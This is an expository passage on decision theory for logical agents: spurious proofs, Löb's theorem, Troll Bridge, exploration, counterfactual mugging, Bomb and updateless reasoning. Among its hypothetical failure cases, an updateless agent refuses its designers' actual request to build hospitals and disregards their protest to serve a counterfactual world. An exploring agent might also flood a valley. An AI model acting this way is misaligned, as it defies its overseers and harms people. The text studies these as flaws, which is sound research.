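The agent should take the $10. But an agent that chooses by searching for proofs can take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing. This proof is spurious, meaning that it shows an action would have a bad result but is valid only because the agent does not take that action.

Benja Fallenstein first noticed that such proofs threaten UDT. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) then built an agent that acts on one. His construction depends on Löb's theorem.

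### Löb's theorem

Let PA stand for Peano arithmetic, let ⊢ mean "proves", and let □S mean "PA proves S". The theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□S → S), then PA ⊢ S.

In words, if PA can prove that S is true if provable, then PA can prove S. Löb thus showed that PA proves □S → S only for sentences it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect PA to prove it for every sentence. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which S is a contradiction. Then □S → S amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

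The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then S". PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable, and therefore it proves S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. We have shown that if L is provable, then S. This statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, S follows. PA can carry out every step of this argument, so it proves S.

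### The spurious proof, line by line

Slepnev's agent receives a proof from another program, search(). If the proof is valid and shows that one action is better than the other, the agent takes the better one. Otherwise it decides by its own means. In Slepnev's first attempt, the agent took the proof itself as an input, but the proof would then have had to contain statements about itself, and no proof is long enough for that. The proof can refer to search() instead, which avoids the problem.

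Let S be the sentence "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0". In Slepnev's version, the second half claims only that the other action brings at most 5, but the argument is the same. Suppose that search() goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of S. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then search() finds a proof of S and passes it to the agent. (The order of the search matters here. If search() also accepted the honest theorem that taking the $10 brings 10, it would have to reach S first.)
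3. The proof is valid and 5 is more than 0, so agent() returns 5.
4. So world() returns 5, and the first half of S is true.
5. Since agent() does not return 10, the second half of S has a false premise, so it is true as well.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The search therefore finds a proof of S, and the agent takes the $5. The axioms used in the proof are all true, and so is S, but S is true only because the agent acted on it.

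*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such arguments can confuse "S is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of S". An agent that looks only for a proof of one arbitrary sentence isn't trying to maximise utility, and its search could never lead it to take the $10. The objection is correct about the general case, because line 2 holds only for some searches. Slepnev's 2010 agent, which collects all the theorems it can find before acting, would take the $10 if its search was long enough to include the honest proof.

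But a designer could create a bad search by accident. Slepnev imagines that world() runs a long calculation before it pays the $10. The honest proof must follow this calculation to the end, while the spurious proof can ignore it. Suppose the honest proof takes a million lines and the spurious one ten thousand. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it finds may then take the $5. Testing might not reveal the fault, because the same kind of spurious proof could also lead the agent to take the $5 when that is the right choice, as it would be if the long calculation ended by paying 0.

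We also can't dismiss the problem just because real computers can't search all proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Critch mainly used it to get a welcome result, that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate.

### Why a better goal doesn't help

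The derivation uses only one fact about the agent's goal, that it ranks 5 above 0. Suppose the goal is Christiano's U instead, and U is 0.9 if the agent cures a disease and 0.1 if it ploughs up farmland. Let S be "if the agent ploughs, U = 0.1, and if it cures, U = 0". With the same kind of search, the same seven lines lead the agent to plough. In general, S can give the true utility of any one action and a lower figure for every other action. The false figures need not be utilities that the world could ever produce.

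This fault is in the decision theory, because it remains when we change the goal and keep the decision theory. A goal that gave every action the same value would hide the fault, but only because no choice could then be a mistake. Contradictory axioms also make an agent choose badly, but a designer can correct those, whereas this fault occurs without any false axiom to correct.

The same thing can happen whenever an agent proves in advance what it will do, because it can then prove anything about the alternatives. Suppose it has proved that it will take the $5. If its axioms are true, it can't act on a proof that the $10 brings a million, because it would then take the $10 and make its earlier conclusion false. It can act on a proof that the $10 brings 0, because it then takes the $5, as it proved it would. An agent with true axioms can therefore underestimate the value of an action forever,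 because the low estimate stops it from taking the action.

A designer could avoid the spurious proof by giving the agent a function that takes its action as an input, the approach Nesov advised against. But in Newcomb's problem, the designer would then have to decide whether changing the input also changes the predictor's forecast.

### Doing whatever one can prove one won't do

Nesov suggested a rule in 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether it can prove from its axioms that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action. People call this the diagonal rule, the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

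If the axioms proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true sentences, they can't prove that the agent won't take the $10. The agent can therefore no longer show that taking the $10 would yield nothing by first showing that it won't take it.

However, the rule makes mistakes in the axioms more dangerous. Suppose a designer wants the agent never to open a dam's floodgates and adds the axiom "agent() is not 'open the floodgates'". The agent can now prove that it won't open them, so it opens them without considering the consequences. The same happens in the earlier contradictory example, where action 2 gives a utility of 15 but no utility can exceed 12. The agent can prove that it won't take action 2, so it takes it.

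The agent also has to know whether a proof exists anywhere, and no search with a fixed limit can rule out a longer proof. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, developed a version with Nesov that removes the limit. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that tells us whether any given program will eventually stop. A program that searches for a proof of some sentence stops only if a proof exists, so the oracle can tell the agent whether the sentence is provable. The agent then works in three steps:

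1. If the axioms prove that agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that the axioms prove "if agent() = a, then world() = u". Give up if some action has no such u.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

In the five-and-ten problem, the text of world() is enough to prove that taking $5 gives utility 5 and taking $10 gives utility 10. Suppose the axioms also proved that taking $10 gives utility 0. Then taking it would make world() equal both 10 and 0, so the axioms would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so the axioms would have proved something false and would be unsound. If the axioms are sound, the agent therefore finds exactly one utility for each action and takes the $10. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, where the same argument shows that the agent takes only box B.

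This design has no length limit or search order that a spurious proof could depend on. It also guarantees that the agent takes the action its axioms prove to be best, if there is one. The agent's behaviour is still determined, but sound axioms can't prove in advance that it will reject a particular action.

But nobody can build a halting oracle, and the agent gives up if even one action has no provable utility. A commenter proposed treating such actions as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call the result optimal. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that step 3 can also fail when utilities are real numbers, because even an oracle may be unable to tell which of two is larger. This matters for a constant utility defined by axioms, because Nesov allowed it to be a real number that no program can compute, though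 he required that the agent be able to rank the possible values.

Some commenters hoped to identify spurious conditionals directly. One suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" whenever the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on how the agent lists its proofs, which nobody knew how to describe in general.

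### The version in provability logic

Provability logic treats "it is provable that" as an operator, □, and studies the laws it obeys. In this logic, UDT takes the form of the best-to-worst search that Soares and Fallenstein describe, and the agent takes a default action if it finds no proof linking any action to an outcome.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some action brings $10. It finds one for taking the $10, so it stops searching. It would consider a proof that taking the $10 brings nothing only if it had found no proof of a better outcome. The agent no longer needs the chicken rule, because a proof that it will reject an action would lead it to take that action or one that provably does as well. No real machine could carry out the agent's unlimited search, but researchers can calculate what it would do in a given problem because computers can efficiently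 check which sentences of provability logic are true.

This version has an optimality result. A decision problem is *fair* if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chooses. For every provably fair problem, there is a true axiom that would let the agent get the best outcome any agent could get. The simplest such axiom lists what each action leads to, for example "action 1 brings $5 and action 2 brings $10", from which the agent can easily prove that action 2 is best. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the added axiom may contain the information the agent was supposed to find. A strong enough axiom about consistency can replace the list, but how strong it must be depends on the problem.

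*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that, in a provably fair problem, the agent does at least as well as any rival decision theory if the agent's axioms can prove which action the rival would take and what the rival would get. The agent might not have found the rival's action by itself, but once it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome, it takes that action or one at least as good.

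An "evil" problem shows why the agent can't do best in every fair problem. Suppose a program works out which of two buttons a particular agent would press in this very problem. That button pays $5 and the other pays $10. The agent therefore gets $5, while an agent that presses the other button gets $10. The problem is fair because, once the program has fixed the payments, anyone who presses a given button gets the same amount. Such a problem exists for every decision theory in this framework.

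This does not contradict the optimality result. Adding an axiom that states each button's payoff would let the agent choose the better one, but that would make it a different agent with its own evil problem. The original agent fails only because it lacks the answer to a calculation about itself, and it would do as well as its rivals if someone told it the answer. That seems a fair excuse when we compare theories, but it is less reassuring if an opponent has the agent's source code and can construct the problem deliberately.

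### When a stronger reasoner does worse

"Agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can reason much further than the predictor. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she can prove, in a limited number of steps, that the agent will take only B. The agent has enough computing power to repeat her whole search for a proof and find out whether she put the million in the box.

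Suppose she found a proof. The agent would repeat her search and learn that B is full. It would then take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But then she would have proved something false, which is impossible if her axioms are sound. So she finds no proof and leaves B empty. The agent discovers this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker agent might get the million. If it can't repeat the predictor's search, it can't work out what is in B independently of its own choice. But it may still be able to prove that B is full if it takes only B and empty if it takes both. If its reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow, she can prove that the agent will take only B, and she fills the box.

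The chicken rule doesn't help the stronger agent. Once it knows that B is empty, it can prove that taking only B brings 0 and taking both brings 1,000, and these results are consistent. Slepnev acknowledged in the discussion of the halting oracle that he and his colleagues had "no good story" for problems like this one. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* discusses similar problems, which reward an action only if a particular proof system can prove that the agent takes it. The agent then has to choose a good action and also be predictable by that system.

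Soares and Fallenstein give another example, a game that Slepnev devised in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this. The agent simulates him, sees the 9, and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

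The agent's answer is the best response to a human who writes 9, but he could safely write 9 because the agent could predict him. Both losses would occur with any goal that values the winnings. The agent might avoid them by settling on a policy before working out what the other party would do, but it would then have to disregard facts it could easily discover.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and the search from best to worst prevent simple spurious proofs, but a more elaborate problem defeats them too. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents results that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0:

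```
world():
    if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, return -10
    if the agent crosses and PA is consistent, return 10
    otherwise return 0
```

The agent looks for proofs in PA of what each action brings, and takes the action with the highest provable utility. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, world() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T is provable and that the agent crosses.
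2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. Together with T, this gives crossing two different utilities, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But PA can also follow the agent's program step by step and prove that it does cross. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and world() returns −10.
6. So if T is provable, then T is true. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.

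The agent finds the proof of T and can also prove that not crossing gives 0, so it never crosses. An earlier presentation, *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, leaves out the troll and has payoffs of 10 for crossing if PA is consistent, 0 for crossing if it isn't, and 5 for not crossing.

Demski's concern is that this agent is *certain* the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not blame it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent.

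One commenter thought the reasoning sounded sane, because if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out where it leads. If she starts by assuming that she would have to be mad to play it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move just because she doesn't expect to play it. This reply seems right, because she has to work out the move's consequences before she can judge whether it is mad.

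Another commenter objected that the result depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll for each program. The agent might then no longer seem to control whether arithmetic is consistent, but it would still reject an action because taking it would be a sign of its own insanity.

The case that refusing to cross is a mistake is stronger when the agent can weigh risks. Suppose it assigns probabilities, gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and normally takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its chicken rule is to cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the bridge is safe, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But suppose it can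 prove that crossing brings −10. Then it would never cross for the expected utility, so it could cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing brings −10, and it doesn't cross. It would still refuse if the explosion brought only −0.000001.

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion, where an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of an illness that it doesn't cause. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of bad logic. He suggests that a proof-searching agent is a kind of evidential agent, since it evaluates an action by adding "I do this" to its beliefs, as if it had observed itself doing it. If he is right, proof search does not fully achieve the aim of TDT, which was to keep the dependence between the agent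 and its predictors while dropping misleading correlations like the one with the lesion.

Without something like the chicken rule, the agent may act on ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but the rule leaves it open to Troll Bridge. Demski thought abandoning the rule would be too drastic unless someone found another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals. He also thought the problem might be too hard, and he did not consider cases like Troll Bridge a major practical concern. They matter mainly as a test of whether a theory of "what would happen if" is correct.

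### Probabilities over mathematical claims

An agent can act on mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved if it assigns them probabilities. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described *logical induction*, a way to assign these probabilities that works like a market. Simple trading programs buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a claim is true, and the market price serves as the claim's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with reasonable computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, the price of "this distant digit of pi is a 7" should settle near 10 cents until someone has time to calculate the digit, and then move to $0 or $1.

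Suppose an agent uses these prices to estimate how much money each action would bring, and faces the five-and-ten problem every day. Some traders bet that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. If it takes the $5 instead, the bets are void and the traders get their money back. If these traders start with enough influence over the prices, the agent takes the $5, and they can make the same bet the next day. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies this as the same problem as the spurious proofs of proof-searching agents. The market corrects false beliefs by making the traders who bet on them lose money, which can't happen when the bet is about an action the agent never takes.

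The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, whatever result it expects. When it takes the $10 by chance, the pessimistic traders lose their bets, and after enough losses they no longer affect the prices. Demski shows that exploration is a weaker form of the chicken rule, which makes the agent take an action if it can prove that it won't. A less strict version of the rule makes the agent take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, and exploration makes it take each action at random with about that probability.

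In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that explores by taking the $5 on 1% of days loses an average of only 5 cents a day. But suppose another available action floods a valley and has a utility of −1,000,000. Exploring that action on 1% of days lowers utility by an average of 10,000 a day, and the agent can expect to flood the valley within a few months. A designer could exclude the action from exploration, but then the agent's beliefs about it would be untested.

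Exploration can also mislead the agent. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem every day, and the predictor can foresee its considered choices but not its random ones. If it normally takes both boxes, B is empty when it randomly takes only B, so taking only B appears to bring nothing. If it normally takes only B, then B is full when it randomly takes both, so taking both appears to bring $1,001,000. In both cases the results favour taking both boxes, as a causal agent would, although an agent that always took only B would get far more. Slepnev raised a similar difficulty in 2011, when a commenter suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. He replied that this works only if all copies of the agent make the same random choices, which is unrealistic in a case like the prisoner's dilemma.

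Exploration doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. A troll can count a random crossing as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge. Demski claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, then find the proof that uses Löb's theorem and stop crossing. Its record of safe crossings doesn't help, because it treats the proof as settling the question.

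An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can avoid this fault. If it starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it keeps crossing and collecting its 10. It may still fail if it starts out pessimistic and the troll punishes each random attempt, but then it is reacting sensibly to its experience. The original fault is therefore specific to agents that reason logically about themselves, including any agent that must work out its influence over a mathematically defined constant.

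Later work has continued to replace proofs with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had blocked progress on this question for agents that act only on proofs, but the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. However, using probabilities doesn't by itself protect an agent's reasoning about its own choice, since the agent in Troll Bridge uses them and still accepts the damaging proof.

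In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski wants an agent that crosses the bridge for the right reasons while giving probability 1 to everything it has proved. One easy way to get the agent across is to keep its judgements about what *would* happen separate from its conditional probabilities. It could then accept the proof that "if I cross, the bridge explodes" and still judge that crossing would be safe. Demski counts this as causal decision theory in a broad sense, even if the dependence is logical rather than physical. But the designer must still say where these judgements come from and how the agent should correct them. An agent with a fixed belief that crossing brings 10 would cross this bridge, but it would also cross one that really was about to collapse.

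## Choosing by prior beliefs instead of present evidence

An updateless agent deliberately judges every policy by the probabilities it started with, even after its observations have ruled out some of the possibilities. Nesov devised counterfactual mugging in 2009 to show what an agent can gain by doing this.

### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Paying will have no effect except to lose the agent $100.

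Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, an agent that updates knows that the $10,000 is out of reach, so it refuses. A UDT agent pays.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai modelled the case as a program. The agent starts with $100. On one side of the coin, the program runs the agent and takes the $100 if it agrees to pay. On the other side, the program runs Omega's prediction of the agent and adds $10,000 if the agent is predicted to pay. An agent that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. This is again $4,950 more than an agent that refuses, which ends with $100 either way.

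LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* contrasts the mugging with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent that follows the updateless policy is itself better off. In the mugging, the benefit goes to another possible version of the agent, and the one that pays has lost $100. The agent pays whether we picture it as caring about all the worlds it once thought possible, in proportion to their original probabilities, or as caring only about obeying a fixed rule for scoring its acts, whatever the consequences.

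### How UDT1.1 chooses a policy

McAllister writes the rule for UDT1.1 as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), adding over every E.

This formula scores a whole policy *f*, whereas the formula for Dai's first version scored one output for the current input. *E* is again one way all the listed programs could run, M(f, E) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is how good *E* would be.

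The formula doesn't include an observation because *f* already assigns an output to every possible observation. Choosing the whole policy at once also helps copies of the agent coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A single policy can assign the left button to 1 and the right button to 2, whereas copies that choose their outputs separately may both press the left button.

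TDT as Yudkowsky first wrote it lacks this feature, because a TDT agent updates on its observations and then compares its actions. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer to the mugging as undefined. It adds that Yudkowsky favoured paying if Omega makes the offer repeatedly, because a reputation for paying helps in the next round. A causal agent could accept that reason too. Someone could make a TDT agent pay by drawing extra arrows in its diagram, but that person would then be making the decision. The dangers below therefore concern UDT, and FDT when it chooses policies.

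### When the prior is wrong

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. This points to a real weakness, because although people agree about fair coins, most of the probabilities in an agent's prior would be its designers' guesses or come from something like the universal prior, which other agents may be able to manipulate.

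A bad prior often does no harm. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to drug A curing a disease and 0.1 to drug B curing it, but B is the cure and a reliable test will show this. The best policy is to give patients whichever drug passes the test, so the agent sees B pass and gives them B, as an agent that updates would. The 0.9 assigned to A doesn't affect this choice, because B never passes in the worlds where A is the cure.

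The 0.9 does matter if the agent's action in the real world affects what happens in the false one. Let H be the hypothesis that there is a predictor with a supply of vaccine. If H is true, the predictor will give a hospital 50 doses, but only if the agent would have thrown away 100 doses on learning that H was false. If H is false, there is no predictor, and the agent has the 100 doses.

| | Doses if H is true | Doses if H is false | Expected doses when H has probability 0.9 |
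|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the stock** | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| **Throw it away** | 50 | 0 | 45 |

H is false, and the agent has conclusive evidence of this. An updating agent keeps its stock and loses nothing. An updateless agent compares an expected gain of 45 with an expected loss of 10, so it throws away 100 doses to benefit a hospital in a world that doesn't exist. It would make this mistake with any prior that gave H a probability above two-thirds.

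More evidence will not help, because the policy already takes into account that the agent will see it. If the same choice comes up every week, the calculation is the same each time, and after a year the agent has wasted 5,200 doses. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "does not learn" in this sense.

The agent would make the same kind of mistake with any goal that values what it gives up, so the goal isn't at fault. A better prior would prevent this particular loss, but an updateless agent can't recover from the bad prior by itself the way an updating agent does.

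Designers cannot write down everything they are unsure about. They know that they have overlooked things, and they normally rely on later evidence to correct these oversights. It is therefore not enough to reply that designers who really believed H with probability 0.9 would want the agent to throw the doses away, and that they should have included any doubt about that figure in the prior.

### Evidence about what the designers want

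The same distinction applies when an agent is learning its designers' wishes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus one. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He argues that an agent maximising expected utility under its prior would have to choose avocado.

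Demski replied that this confuses a policy with an act. Under the prior, "eat whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility than "eat avocado whatever happens", so the agent chooses hummus. Demski is right about this case, and the same reasoning explains why the agent gave patients drug B. An updateless agent can learn what its designers want and act on it, as long as its response to one set of wishes has no effect in worlds where they want something else.

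Suppose an agent's utility measures, from 0 to 1, how fully its designers get what they want. Its prior gives probability 0.9 to their wanting forests protected and 0.1 to their wanting hospitals built. They ask for hospitals. But the agent thinks that if they had wanted forests, another AI would have been cutting some down, and would have cut fewer if it predicted that the agent would refuse to build hospitals. The refusal would then raise utility in the forest case from 0.6 to 0.8. Under its prior, building the hospitals is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and refusing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. So the agent refuses its actual designers' request to improve the outcome in a case that didn't occur. Protesting wouldn't change its decision, because a protest is only more evidence that they want hospitals, which the policy has already allowed for.

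Nobody knows how common such links between worlds would be, but an agent with a broad prior would consider more of them than its designers could check.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's main example, the agent accepts certain death. It must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she tells the agent that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. It is the last agent in the universe, so nobody will respond to its choice.

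According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, the box would have been empty, and the agent would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

Defenders answer that we should judge the agent's policy. An agent that always takes Left burns once in 10²⁴ cases and saves $100 in the rest, so taking Right is the better policy only for an agent that values its life at more than $10²⁶. Demski adds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should compare how agents do over that whole process. On this view, MacAskill describes the one case in 10²⁴ that goes badly. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About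 Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence, also relies on the agent and the predictor computing the same function.

MacAskill can accept that it is good to *be* an agent that takes Left and still say that taking Left is wrong. He proposes using causal decision theory to assess characters and acts separately. But designers choose what kind of agent to build, so the policy seems the right thing for them to judge. MacAskill replies that the best procedure to build into an AI will then be much messier than any of these theories and will depend on facts about the world and the machine's computing power.

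The defence also assumes that the predictor's record is as good as the agent believes, and a bomb in Left is strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everybody. Then taking Left is the better policy only if the agent values its life at less than about $100 million. An updateless agent whose prior allows for fraud will take this into account. If its prior excludes fraud, it will take Left and burn, even after seeing the bomb.

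A commenter pointed out that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when there is a bomb, so UDT gives the answer MacAskill wants. If it sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person might reason that if she is in a simulation, it will end whatever she does, so she should choose as if she were real and take Right. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because its utility function scores whole histories of the world and does not mark one person in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for humans but not for AI, since designers have no reason to give an AI selfish values.

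### When the unknown fact is mathematical

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging, which could have landed the other way, with a digit of pi. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because it is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might think odd and even equally likely, so paying looks worth $4,950 on average, as it does with the coin. After calculating the digit, the agent knows that the world in which it wins is contradictory.

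Omega also has to work out what the agent would do if the digit had the opposite parity. Nesov suggested that Omega could find the step in the agent's code that calculates the parity, reverse its result, and run the altered code. This works if all the agent's knowledge of the digit comes from that step. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on the details of Omega's program. Nesov agreed that this change would be much harder to make, because knowing that 1 is odd affects so much else in the agent's mind. There is an objective answer if Omega only considers what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even.

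*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying anyway. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and the AI will receive the winnings. Its only decision is whether the successor should pay if Omega asks. Making the successor pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI will take that bet, so the successor must pay even after proving that the digit is even. An AI that wouldn't want to replace itself must already behave like that successor. It then needs a fixed prior over mathematical statements, and must keep bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

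Participants in the discussion tried to avoid this conclusion. One argued that an agent learns from ordinary observations which possible world it is in, while a mathematical discovery changes its view of which worlds are possible. He thought the agent should probably not pay. Another suggested that Omega should go by whichever claim about the agent has the shorter proof from the false premise about the digit. A critic asked why an agent should lose money merely because the digit was easy to calculate.

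*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from 2013, suggests that an agent following the right theory would refuse to calculate certain things. It would pay Omega without using the digit, but would calculate the digit if someone offered a plain bet on it. With an even bet of $100, for example, guessing wins nothing on average and calculating wins $100. It is difficult to say in general which facts the agent should not calculate. A comment under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes a logically updateless agent as one that commits itself before working out very much, so that even a weak predictor can foresee its actions.

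This matters a great deal for a constant utility, because all of the agent's uncertainty about the utility's value is logical. Newcomb's problem can be written as a program a few lines long, so we can separate the facts the agent should use from the total it must not learn too early. But Christiano's U involves a simulated person with unlimited computing power, and nobody has a rule for sorting the facts about what she would submit in this way.

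An agent that uses every fact it can prove may do worse against a slower predictor, as in "agent simulates predictor", but one that keeps its first guesses about mathematics may continue to serve a reading of its goal that it has disproved. Suppose this second agent initially assigns probability 0.9 to U rewarding forests, then proves that U rewards hospitals. If its policy links the two cases, as in the earlier example, it will still refuse to build the hospitals. The example about the designers required a mistaken belief about people, but this failure requires only a mistaken guess about the result of a calculation.

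### Dai's list of unsolved problems

In 2023 Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. His post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists seven problems he had hoped to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. They include the lack of a workable way to be updateless about logic, and the question of how to define "what would happen if" for mathematical facts. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do, and it leaves no room for the selfish values that people seem to have. It treats disagreements about how to reason from one's own existence as differences in preference, without explaining where those preferences should come from.

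The other two problems concern games between several agents. Suppose that 99% of a population are TDT or UDT agents, the rest are causal agents, and nobody can tell them apart. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. The UDT agents cooperate, because most of their partners will do the same, and get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The causal agents defect and get an average of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. A causal agent therefore has no incentive to become a UDT agent, and Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT. He also finds game theory in general more confusing under UDT than for causal agents.

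One commenter replied that the smaller group does better because its members look after fewer agents, whatever decision theory they follow. Dai answered that a lone UDT agent among causal agents would have no such advantage, so the decision theory must matter. Another commenter thought the example showed only a familiar fact about games, that a player benefits when others wrongly believe that the player's choice is correlated with theirs.

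Vanessa Kosoy disputed Dai's claim that most of the problems were wide open. In her approach, an agent starts by assuming that the world will allow it the best possible result, then lowers its demands until it reaches a result it can secure. Two sufficiently similar such agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though very different ones may both defect. During the discussion, she corrected some of her claims and accepted that the problems were still open. She still thought that recent progress supported the intuition behind UDT, but Dai was not persuaded.

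Part of their disagreement was about the prior. Dai said he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy thought no prior could be best in every world, and proposed that an AI learn its user's prior, starting from some reasonable measure of simplicity. She expected different measures to lead to similar results. Learning the user's prior would help with the danger of a mistaken prior, but the agent would have to do it before becoming updateless, and the user's prior may be mistaken too.

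### Open-minded updatelessness

Martín Soto replied to Dai that he and Demski were working on a formal version of logical updatelessness based on logical induction, and that they had run into some of the problems on the list. Other researchers have tried to relax the rule that the prior never changes. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have failed to think of a relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior to include it and re-evaluates its policy using the revised prior. It still doesn't update on ordinary evidence about possibilities it had already considered.

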